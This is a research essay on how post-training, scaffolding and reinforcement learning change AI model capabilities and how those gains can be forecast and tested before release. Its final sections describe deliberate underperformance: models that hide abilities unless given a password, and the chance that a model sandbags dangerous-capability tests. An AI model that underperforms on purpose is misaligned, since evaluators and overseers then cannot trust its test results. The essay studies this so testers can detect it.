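The 25-point gain was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent. Davidson and colleagues use public estimates, which OpenAI has not confirmed, to say that GPT-4 took roughly ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5. If that is right, OpenAI's post-training improved performance on these tasks about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, though this figure is too rough to rely on.

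METR gives reasons why its estimates of the gains may be too high. It chose tasks that seemed suitably difficult for these agents, and in some families it kept tasks only if an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had some success with them. This tends to exaggerate the differences between agents in that range of ability. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, which would probably have done better with more work on the prompts.

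Other features of the experiment may have made the gains look too small. OpenAI had probably already trained its models on work similar to these tasks, so there might be more room for easy improvement on more dangerous tasks. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which allowed supervised fine-tuning and probably changed only a small adapter. METR also left many obvious techniques untried. It had put less work into adapting its agent to GPT-3.5 Turbo than to GPT-4, which probably widened the gap between the two models and made the gain from post-training look smaller by comparison. METR ran the experiment to help decide how large a safety margin its testing guidelines should recommend.

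Both studies describe models from 2020 to 2023, before developers began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning for reasoning. They remain useful for their methods and as evidence that cheap enhancements had large effects even then, but their multipliers should not be applied to current models.

### One base model, several results

The cleanest way to measure post-training is to keep the base model fixed and change only what comes after it. Companies rarely publish enough to allow this. According to an Interconnects essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that most of the improvement in Claude 3.6 and 3.7 came from post-training, but he gave no breakdown. Open models provide better evidence. The same essay reports that a second round of work on OLMoE Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, raised its average score from 35 to 48. The team left pre-training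 mostly unchanged, so the base model was nearly fixed.

DeepSeek's models make a stricter comparison possible, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1 share a base model, and only R1 also had supervised fine-tuning and rewards for helpfulness. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores:

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese olympiad mathematics) | 88.1% | 78.8% |
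| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 12.2% | 53.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers to general requests) | 24.7% | 87.6% |

The effect of post-training on this base model varied so much between tests that no single number describes it. The extra training barely changed the AIME score, more than quadrupled the code-editing score, and came with lower scores on two of the harder science and mathematics tests.

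R1-Zero's reinforcement learning ran for about 198 hours on 512 chips (roughly 101,000 chip-hours). DeepSeek-V3's full training took 2.788 million chip-hours on the same type of chip, according to DeepSeek's own account, quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026). R1-Zero's 62-point gain on AIME therefore took about 3.6% as much computing as training DeepSeek-V3. R1 took a further 80 hours on 512 chips, but it depended on R1-Zero's solutions, so those 80 hours don't include all the computing needed to make it.

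*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives a fuller account for Olmo 3. The Allen Institute post-trained each Olmo 3 base model into a Think version, which reasons at length before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly.

| Model | Chip-hours for the shared base | Chip-hours for its own post-training | Share of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 246,513 | 4,169 | 1.7% |
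| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 246,513 | 10,046 | 4.1% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 32B | 1,120,912 | 7,128 | 0.6% |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 1,120,912 | 96,561 | 8.6% |

The "shared base" in this accounting includes a first round of supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning, which both versions received, so the true shares for post-training are somewhat higher. They can't be much higher for the larger model, because pre-training alone took about 1.05 million of its 1.12 million hours.

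The larger Think model's post-training used 17 times as much energy as the Instruct model's, mainly because the answers it wrote during reinforcement learning averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Producing those answers took 87% of the energy, and the chips that updated the weights were idle about three-quarters of the time while waiting for more. Across both sizes, reinforcement learning improved on the preference-trained models by 8 to 13 points on tests of following instructions and by 5 to 6 points on tests of complex reasoning. A developer thus spent up to a tenth of the base model's cost on gains that were useful but, on these tests, far smaller than R1-Zero's. Part of the difference is that the Olmo models had already learned from worked reasoning before reinforcement learning began.

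The Allen Institute then continued the same training for another 21 days to produce Olmo 3.1 Think, using about 113,000 chip-hours. At the $2 per chip-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume, that comes to about $226,000, compared with $2.75 million for the 56 days from the start of pre-training to the first Think model.

### The cost of finding a recipe

These costs cover only the final runs, so they greatly understate what the developer spent. Morrison and colleagues found that experiments, failed runs and searches for good settings took 82% of the chip-hours used to train Olmo 3. The share was 68.5% for pre-training and 91 to 93% for reinforcement learning, where each chip-hour of a final run took at least ten chip-hours of development. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the team behind Tülu 3, an earlier post-training recipe, ran on the order of thousands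 of experiments and evaluations on models with about 7 billion parameters.

Making the training data also took a lot of computing. The Olmo team used about 4.9 million chip-hours on a supercomputer to write synthetic examples and filter out problems that were already too easy for the model. Those chips are weaker than the ones used for training, so the hours are not comparable with training hours. Morrison and colleagues estimate that this work still emitted slightly more carbon dioxide than all the final training runs combined, including pre-training.

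The claim that post-training costs a few percent of pre-training is therefore true mainly for developers who follow a known recipe and use existing data. Developers who have to work out the recipe themselves pay many times more. The Allen Institute published its recipe and data, so later developers can avoid much of that expense.

### Training or longer thinking?

Training a model to reason at length raises its score by making it better at each step and by making it use more computing on every question. In its 2025 analysis *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to measure the total gain and how much of it came from each source.

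The analysis first fits an S-shaped curve that relates pre-training compute to benchmark scores within one family of models. It then finds the compute at which the curve reaches a reasoning model's score, and divides that by the compute of the model's non-reasoning counterpart. For OpenAI's o1 compared with GPT-4o, the gain is about 9-fold on graduate-level science questions. Across several pairs of models and three tests of science and mathematics, the estimates range from about 1 to 100 and centre on roughly 10. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts.

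To separate the effects of training and longer thinking, Epoch AI compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. The results suggested that the two effects were about equal. This probably overstates the effect of training, because even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the gain attributed to training came from extra computation at use. The same problem affects R1-Zero, whose answers grew much longer during training. Epoch AI's comparison also assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

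Reasoning models did better than their counterparts on most of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, but no better on about a tenth of them. For example, they improved little at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction. Epoch AI suggests that mathematics and code benefit most because a program can check the answers, although it admits that this doesn't explain every case.

### A 36-point difference without training

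In September 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that makes tests of general reasoning, published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The test consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with one harness (the scaffolding through which a test runs the model) and 99.9% with another, both on the same day and with the same weights.

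The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it grows too long (called compaction).

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
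|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

At the same maximum reasoning setting, the two harnesses' scores differ by 36 points. More computation can't explain the gap, because the better runs were cheaper, and the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens on the games that both harnesses solved. The reasoning setting mattered a lot with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter, so an enhancement that helps a lot in one set-up may help very little in another.

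OpenAI had found the same effect two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens.

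No training took place between the two scores in either comparison, but earlier training may explain why the difference was so large. OpenAI says it trains its models with their past reasoning available. A harness that discards this reasoning puts such a model in conditions it was not trained for. Separating the effect of the harness from the effect of that training would require the same experiment on a model trained without retained reasoning, and neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize reports one. OpenAI also has an interest in the higher scores. ARC Prize, which has no such stake, confirmed the effect for Astra but kept the Standard harness for comparisons between companies.

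Comparing scores across the two harnesses can badly distort an estimate of progress. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage made the same comparison. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That gain is still very large, but these scores can't show how much of it came from a better base model and how much from better post-training.

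## Can later gains be forecast?

The simplest way to forecast AI progress is to plot past models' scores against their training compute and extend the trend to larger amounts of compute. This made sense while developers improved their models mainly by enlarging pre-training. Much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from a millionfold increase in pre-training, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*.

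Forecasts based on total training compute go wrong when post-training improves, because post-training used to be a small part of the total. If a developer uses 100 units of compute on pre-training and 1 on post-training, a typical ratio until about September 2024, tripling post-training raises the total only from 101 to 103, so the forecast hardly changes. Tripling pre-training would raise the total to 301. Yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that, with the new methods for training reasoning models, tripling post-training helped at least as much as tripling pre-training. OpenAI's o1, which Epoch AI compared with GPT-4o, was an early example.

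### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Until GPT-5, released in August 2025, each whole-number generation of GPT used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, although it did better on many useful tasks such as coding and search. A forecaster who knew only the two compute totals would have ranked the models in the wrong order. Laws that classify models by training compute have the same problem.

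Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, the newer methods could have reached the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same post-training budget. The total would fall about ninefold, from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI calls this a rough estimate from limited data, and the saving varies with the benchmark.

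Epoch AI argues that OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself because post-training a larger model takes more time and compute. The model has to make a great many attempts at training tasks, and each experiment is more expensive. Good training tasks also take time to build. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, particularly Anthropic, whose models had been better at coding, so it probably pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. This explanation is plausible, but it is an outsider's inference.

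The comparison covers only the final training runs. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may well have taken more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5. A forecaster who tracked total research compute would have had less reason to expect a weaker model.

Other models besides GPT-5 departed from the trend. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, while the largest training runs were growing fivefold a year, or about 56-fold over the same period.

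Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but checking the prediction would require a reliable figure for its training compute and an agreed way of counting it. For example, if a large model writes the training data for a smaller one, the smaller model's total could reasonably include the compute used to train the larger one.

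### How fast reinforcement learning can grow

The gains that took little compute came from enlarging a stage that had started very small, and that growth can't continue for long. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025) starts from OpenAI's statement that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, which almost certainly refers to reinforcement learning compute. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1, at a time when total training compute was growing about fourfold a year.

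Tenfold growth in reinforcement learning compute every four months is thousandfold growth in a year. If total training compute grows fourfold over the same year, reinforcement learning's share rises by a factor of 250. At that rate, a share of 1% would reach 100% in about ten months, and a share of 0.1% in about fifteen. After that, reinforcement learning could grow only as fast as total compute. Epoch AI expected this slowdown perhaps within a year, and wrote in a later essay on GPT-5 that the current growth probably couldn't last "much more than a year".

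The starting share was hard to estimate. Epoch AI put reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 at about 20% of the operations used to pre-train its base model, whereas by DeepSeek's own figures, R1-Zero and R1 together took about 5% of the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3. The different units may explain part of the gap. But when the share is growing 250-fold a year, a fourfold error in the starting point moves the date of the slowdown by only about three months.

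The amount of reinforcement learning a model had can't be inferred from its scores. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used less than 1% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning less than 0.01%. Both scored well because their makers had first fine-tuned them on worked solutions from other reasoning models.

Later evidence mostly supports the argument. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord cites a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, suggesting that the company already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At those rates, a tenfold increase takes 20 to 25 months. Spending is only a rough guide to training compute, because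 it also covers running models for customers and because each dollar buys more compute as chips improve.

Slower growth in compute doesn't have to mean equally slow growth in ability. Epoch AI says that better data and algorithms, rather than compute, may have produced most of the progress in reasoning models. Its earlier essay *The promise of reasoning models* got the direction of progress right from very little information. It noted that DeepSeek had spent only about $1 million on R1's reinforcement learning and predicted much better results as companies spent more. A forecaster can infer from a fact like that that there is room for improvement, but not how large the improvement will be.

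### Fine-tuning small models to predict larger ones

Skills that no current model shows are especially hard to forecast. On some tests, models score no better than guessing until they reach a certain scale, after which scores begin to climb. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict that point using only models that had not reached it. They found that fine-tuning for the task let weaker models score better than guessing, and that more fine-tuning data let still weaker models do so.

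Researchers took copies of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model saved at different stages of pre-training and fine-tuned each on different amounts of data, often just a few hundred examples. They measured a model's progress by its pre-training loss (how badly it predicts text), since models of different sizes with the same loss tended to do equally well. They then fitted a curve relating the amount of fine-tuning data to the point in pre-training where scores began to climb. They extended this curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt to forecast when larger models' scores would begin to climb without fine-tuning.

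Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters showed where the climb actually began. On four standard tests, the forecasts came within 0.1 of the true loss. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they worked for models with up to 4.3 times the compute of those used to make the forecasts. The limit was 3.9 times on GSM8K and only about twice on tests of grammar and common sense. The GSM8K result was somewhat shaky, because one forecast made from an intermediate amount of compute narrowly missed.

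Snell and colleagues' method forecasts across only a fourfold increase in compute, whereas a new GPT generation used to mean a hundredfold increase. They acknowledge that this range is far short of the thousandfold increase across which OpenAI had reported forecasting skills that its smaller models already showed.

They also made a forecast for the APPS programming problems, a harder test on which the largest Llama 2 model solved only 0.16% with one attempt at each. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this without training a Llama 2 model of that size on similar data.

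The method shows that light fine-tuning can reveal something about a larger model before anyone builds it. But the method needs training examples for the skill in question, and Snell and colleagues expect it may work less well for agents, which must combine many skills. They also don't know why fine-tuning moves the starting point. It may bring out a hidden ability or speed up a change that further pre-training would have caused.

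### Patterns across many models

Another way to get more data is to use models that others have already trained. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) collected standard test scores for 77 base models from 21 families. The scores were so closely correlated that three combined measures, roughly corresponding to general ability, reasoning and programming, captured about 97% of the variation.

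They used these measures to forecast how much stronger models would gain on GSM8K from chain-of-thought prompting and from self-consistency, a form of majority voting, here with five answers. They fitted the relationship on 47 weaker models, none trained with more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and tested it on 30 stronger ones. The forecasts were accurate, and more reliable than those based on model size or training compute. Chain-of-thought prompting also gained more from scale than self-consistency did.

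In May 2024, Ruan and colleagues published forecasting formulas for models that did not exist yet. That September they checked the formulas against 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts held up on several tasks where ability had seemed to appear suddenly. Successful forecasts for new models are stronger evidence than a good fit to old data.

Neither enhancement changes the weights, so the results are weak evidence about reinforcement learning, which can use vastly different amounts of training compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) is more relevant because it includes models with many kinds of post-training. It estimates a high percentile of the scores that post-trained models reach with a given amount of pre-training compute, and studies how stable that percentile is over time. A high percentile is more useful than an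 average to someone worried about what a capable team might get out of a base model.

### Curves for reinforcement learning

The most precise forecasts concern a single training run. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the early part of a run and used it to predict the rest. If C is the compute spent so far on reinforcement learning and R(C) the average share of attempts that succeed, then

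R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

R0 is the success rate before the run. A is the ceiling the curve approaches as compute grows. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. The table shows the effect of B, using invented values of 30% for R0, 60% for A and 4,000 chip-hours for Cmid.

| Chip-hours | Success rate with B = 1 | Success rate with B = 2 |
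|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36% | 32% |
| 4,000 | 45% | 45% |
| 16,000 | 54% | 58% |
| 64,000 | 58% | 60% |

In both columns, the last fourfold increase in compute yields a much smaller gain than the one before it. The run with the higher B is behind at 1,000 chip-hours and ahead at 16,000, so a forecaster who compared only early scores would pick the wrong run.

Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics. Every 100 steps, they measured its success rate on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted the curve to results from roughly 1,500 to 50,000 chip-hours, because including earlier results made the fits unstable. The curve closely predicted the results up to 100,000 chip-hours. A similar forecast for a larger model, fitted to results up to 16,000 chip-hours, remained accurate up to 45,000. Across three repeat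 runs, the fitted ceiling varied by about 2 percentage points either way.

The curve applies to one model, one set of training data and one recipe. Changing any of them can move the ceiling, and the original curve cannot predict the effect. In one experiment, computing the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer answers and using larger batches of problems both slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. The larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

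The forecasts also covered only new problems of the same kind. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such forecasts extend to other subjects. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems and, in a separate run, on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps and continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute.

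They compared the S-shaped curve with a log-linear one, on which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points without limit. Both fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly and were often nearly indistinguishable. After that, the mathematics run followed the log-linear curve more closely, while the run that included code levelled off on several tests, as the S-shaped curve predicts. The early data had not shown which would happen. Cheng and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that both curves closely approximate the same learning process over a limited range, so a good fit over that range is little evidence about the ceiling.

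Forecasts of mathematics scores and of the average across tests were reliable at twice the compute, but forecasts for coding and planning were much less reliable. Doubling the compute is also a small extrapolation compared with the tenfold jump in compute from o1 to o3.

### Many attempts as an early sign

A forecaster who can't afford a training run can sample the base model many times and look for rare successes. If the model solves a problem in five of 1,000 attempts, and a program can identify the correct ones, reinforcement learning can reward them. The model could well learn to solve that problem reliably soon.

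A high pass@k is a poor predictor of the score after training. In the runs by Yue and colleagues, using the base model's 256-attempt score as a forecast would have overestimated the trained score by more than 40 points, although longer or better training might have closed some of the gap.

The measure can also underestimate later gains. On the BoxNet task, Cheng and colleagues' Qwen base model succeeded on 3.8% of single attempts and solved 34.0% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. After training on mathematics, the figures were 9.9% and 51.0%, so 34% was not the limit of what training could achieve, even though the training included no BoxNet problems. In mathematics, 1,024-attempt scores more often fell, as Yue and colleagues had found.

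Whether training raised or lowered coverage depended on details that the base model's score doesn't show. Adding coding problems to the training reversed its effect on coverage of CodeContests, a set of programming problems. Training on the same mathematics moved coverage of the 2025 AIME in opposite directions for Qwen and Gemma.

Part of the reason is statistical. With 1,024 attempts, a model is almost certain to solve a problem on which it succeeds 1% of the time. If it succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average, the chance of at least one success is 63%. Halving that success rate lowers the chance to 39%, and doubling it raises the chance to 86%. The score at large k therefore depends heavily on problems that the model almost never solves, and small changes in its success rates on those problems can raise or lower the score.

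Training also changes which approaches a model tries. Cheng and colleagues used a language model to sort solutions to 240 questions by their main strategy. After training, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. This helps when the favoured strategy is right but hurts when a problem needs another one. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 attempts at the question. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that those strategies were new, because a strategy the base model used 5% of the time would have a 44% chance of not appearing in them.

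In forecasting, pass@k is most useful for finding skills to watch. If a model succeeds repeatedly and its solutions are sound, that is good evidence that training could develop the skill. Failure on every attempt is much weaker evidence that training couldn't, especially if the model ran out of room to answer or lacked a tool it needed.

### A general forecast of enhancements

Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to make a broader forecast for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk assessment. They used Davidson and colleagues' estimates of compute-equivalent gain to project how the gains from enhancements add up over the years after a base model appears. This matters most for models whose weights are public or stolen, because other people can keep improving them and the developer can't take them back.

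They arrived at very rough growth rates. They warned that the work contained a lot of guesswork, not all of it well justified, and untidy conceptual choices, and said they had published it early to get feedback. Their main conclusion was that the existing data were insufficient. They wanted experiments on how well different enhancements combine, and direct tests of dangerous abilities instead of an average across tasks. Those proposals are more useful than the growth rates. As the AlphaCode results showed, adding up separate gains can badly misstate the effect of combining them.

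### Will reinforcement learning keep paying?

In October 2025, Ord argued that reinforcement learning gives poor returns on compute and that the period when its gains took little compute was nearly over. In two charts that OpenAI had published for o1, using 100 times as much compute to answer questions raised the AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The reinforcement learning line is about half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so Ord estimated that going from 20% to 80% through training would take 10,000 times the compute. A later chart covering o1 and o3 fitted this estimate, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% as training compute increased 10,000-fold.

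By this rule, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improves performance about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens. Ord combined this rule with outside estimates of how thinking time compares with pre-training. He concluded that matching the gain from one GPT generation to the next would take about a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

Such poor returns were still worthwhile when reinforcement learning used little compute. If it uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only about 9%. Once it uses as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase after GPT-5. He thought later gains would have to come mainly from longer thinking, which developers pay for every time somebody uses the model.

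In the discussion that followed *How well does RL scale?*, one reader objected that training lets a model solve problems that an earlier model could not solve however long it thought. On this view, comparing the two slopes misses the main purpose of training. Ord agreed that reinforcement learning makes longer reasoning useful, and said that most of its benefit came from this. The benefit therefore brings higher running costs. The reader expected customers to pay those costs, because a model that can complete longer tasks is worth more. Ord doubted that most consumers, who pay around a dollar a day at most, would pay hundreds of times more.

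Another reader pointed out a gap in Ord's explanation, which linked the poor returns to how little information a model receives from rewards compared with predicting text. If reinforcement learning needed 10,000 times more compute throughout, the curve would shift to the right on a logarithmic scale but keep the same slope. The slope would be flatter only if the inefficiency got worse as training continued. This objection affects Ord's explanation more than his measurements, since he read the slopes directly from the charts.

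Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes Ord's framing as useful but objects that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly and that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. Both criticisms are fair. The main charts cover one company's models on one mathematics contest, and OpenAI had removed the compute figures from the o1 charts. Ord's comparison of o3 with GPT-5 also assumes GPT-5 used ten times as much reinforcement learning, which is roughly what a forecaster would want to find out. Khatri and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, because a better recipe can change both the slope and the ceiling.

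Ord's argument about budgets is stronger than his exact exchange rate. A stage that already uses half of all training compute can't grow another thousandfold without greatly increasing the total, whatever its returns. Progress could still continue, and Ord accepted that his remark about losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence sounded stronger than he intended. GPT-6 Astra's large gain over GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 came after his essay, though the scores don't show how much of it came from reinforcement learning.

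### What a forecast should state

Many forecasts are hard to check because they leave out conditions that affect whether they come true. For example, "This model will be able to write working exploits" could refer to the model as released, the same model with better tools, or a version trained for another 100,000 chip-hours.

A forecaster should name the base model, the amount and kind of further training, and the training data. They should also specify the tools and scaffolding, the number of attempts, the limit on answer length and what counts as a success, and give a date and a probability or range. An invented example is "By 1 July 2027, a team that trains this base model for up to 20,000 chip-hours on public coding problems, and gives it a code runner, has a 70% chance of scoring above 50% on this test with one attempt per problem."

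A forecast depends on its date even if the model's weights never change, because people will find better recipes in the meantime. A forecast for a known recipe can have a fairly narrow range, since Khatri and colleagues found that repeat runs varied by only 2 points either way. A forecast of the best result anyone will get from the model by a given date needs a wider range, because a single change in numerical precision moved the ceiling by 9 points in the same experiments.

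## Can fine-tuning before release show what a model could do?

Before releasing a model, a developer can fine-tune a copy and test what it learns to do, which most forecasters can't. If the worry is that someone will later tune the model to write working exploits, the developer can train the copy to write them and measure the result. Success shows that the model can learn the task and roughly how much training it takes. Failure is much harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, or the tester may have used a poor prompt, a faulty tool or unsuitable training data. The model might also underperform deliberately, which would make a low score weak evidence about its ability.

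If a tester fails to draw out an ability and concludes that the model lacks it, the developer may release the model with too few safeguards and learn of the mistake only when a customer finds a better prompt. If the tester credits the model with an ability it lacks, the developer delays a useful product or restricts it for no reason.

### Which failures would a little more work remove?

In March 2024, METR published guidelines for estimating what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, without the tester having to make all of those improvements first.

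The tester starts with basic fine-tuning, so that the model follows instructions, uses tools and works as an agent. The model also needs a command line, room to reason before it acts, and a way to handle tasks too long for its context (the text it can take in at once). If it is still noticeably worse at these basics than earlier models, the tester has more work to do. If there are several versions of the model, the tester uses the strongest.

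The tester then sorts the failed attempts into spurious failures, real failures and trade-offs. METR calls a failure spurious if it has little to do with ability and a small amount of training, better scaffolding or a bug fix would remove it on nearly any task. For example, the model might refuse on ethical grounds or wrongly claim that it can't use the internet, or the agent software might cut off the end of its instructions. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea or keeps losing track of its goal. A trade-off has an obvious fix that would help with the task at hand but might do damage elsewhere. For example, a model that runs out of tokens because it checks every step would finish this task if it checked less, but it might then make more mistakes on others.

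Refusals are easy to classify, but other habits are harder. METR suggests that a failure is probably spurious if it recurs in the same direction and an attentive person without special expertise could spot and correct it. A model that always underestimates the difficulty of tasks has a bias that training could correct. If its estimates are wrong in both directions, it has poor judgment, which is a real failure.

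The tester makes these fixes on a development set of tasks, removing every spurious failure and working on the other problems until no major type remains, or until fixing the five most important causes only reveals new ones. The model then attempts a separate test set, because fixes that suit the quirks of the development tasks may not help with new tasks. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the fixes were too specific to the development tasks.

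The tester can still correct spurious failures that turn up in the test by fixing the problem and running the task again, patching the mistake and letting the model continue, or counting the task as a success. The tester does not correct real failures. With trade-offs, the tester may either correct the failures during the test or make a reasonable attempt to fix them on the development set and accept those that remain.

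How a tester sorts failures can determine whether a model gets safeguards. Suppose a developer has decided to add safeguards to any model that completes at least 40 of 100 test tasks, and its new model completes 32. Of the 68 failures, the tester judges 18 spurious, 14 trade-offs and 36 real. After the tester fixes the causes of the spurious failures and reruns those tasks, the model completes 11 of them, which raises its total to 43, above the threshold.

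| How the tester treats the failures | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Lets every failure stand | 32 |
| Fixes and reruns the spurious ones | 43 |
| Counts the spurious ones as successes | 50 |
| Counts the spurious ones and the trade-offs as successes | 64 |

Only the uncorrected score is below the developer's limit. But if the tester had classed four of the 11 recoverable failures as real, the corrected score would have been 39. A tester whose employer wants to release the model has a motive to class failures that way, so METR asks for a written explanation of each failure, which an outsider can check against the transcripts. Rerunning only the failures also biases the score upward, because the model passes some tasks by luck on the second try, while the tasks it passed by luck the first time are not rerun. That bias is tolerable when the purpose is to avoid underestimating the model.

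METR called its recommendations informed guesses. It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the types of failure behave as described. As one check, it proposed trying the procedure on a "password-locked" model, in which the experimenters have deliberately hidden an ability and so know it is there.

### Can training recover an ability that someone has hidden?

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, so the ability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that works. A reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, it can ask the model to translate as a professional translator would, but it can't include a French–English dictionary.

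The researchers trained models with about 7 billion parameters to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password showed what the model could do, so they could check how much of that ability fine-tuning recovered without the password. The main tests covered programming, competition mathematics, explaining what is wrong with faulty code, and MMLU's multiple-choice questions.

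On the three tasks with long answers, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 were not much better than four. MMLU, where each answer is a single letter, took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a whole written answer is more informative than a single letter and harder to memorise. A four-option answer contains at most two bits of information, so 300 of them contain at most 75 bytes, about as much as one line of text.

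Training on part of a task usually restored performance on the rest. In mathematics, demonstrations from one category or one level of difficulty worked about as well as demonstrations from all of them. Training on one locked subject could even unlock others that the researchers had hidden behind different passwords, though on MMLU the results varied by subject. Demonstrations from a subject that had not been locked were not very effective, so training a model on harmless material may not reveal its dangerous abilities to a tester.

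Poor demonstrations limited what training could recover. When the examples came from Llama 7B, which often got the answers wrong, the locked model overtook Llama 7B but often stayed far below the level it showed with the password, however many examples it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and argue that their result weakens the conclusions one can draw from such tests. On faulty code, the model fell short of its password level even with good demonstrations, probably because that level came from preference training, which did better than copying the reference answers.

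If nobody can write good demonstrations but a program can mark the answers, a tester can use reinforcement learning. In one method, the locked model attempted 640 problems, trained on its best 64 answers and repeated the process 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and faulty-code tasks. It worked less well in mathematics, because the locked model imitated such a weak model that there was very little to reward. When the locked model started out producing random text, training recovered nothing.

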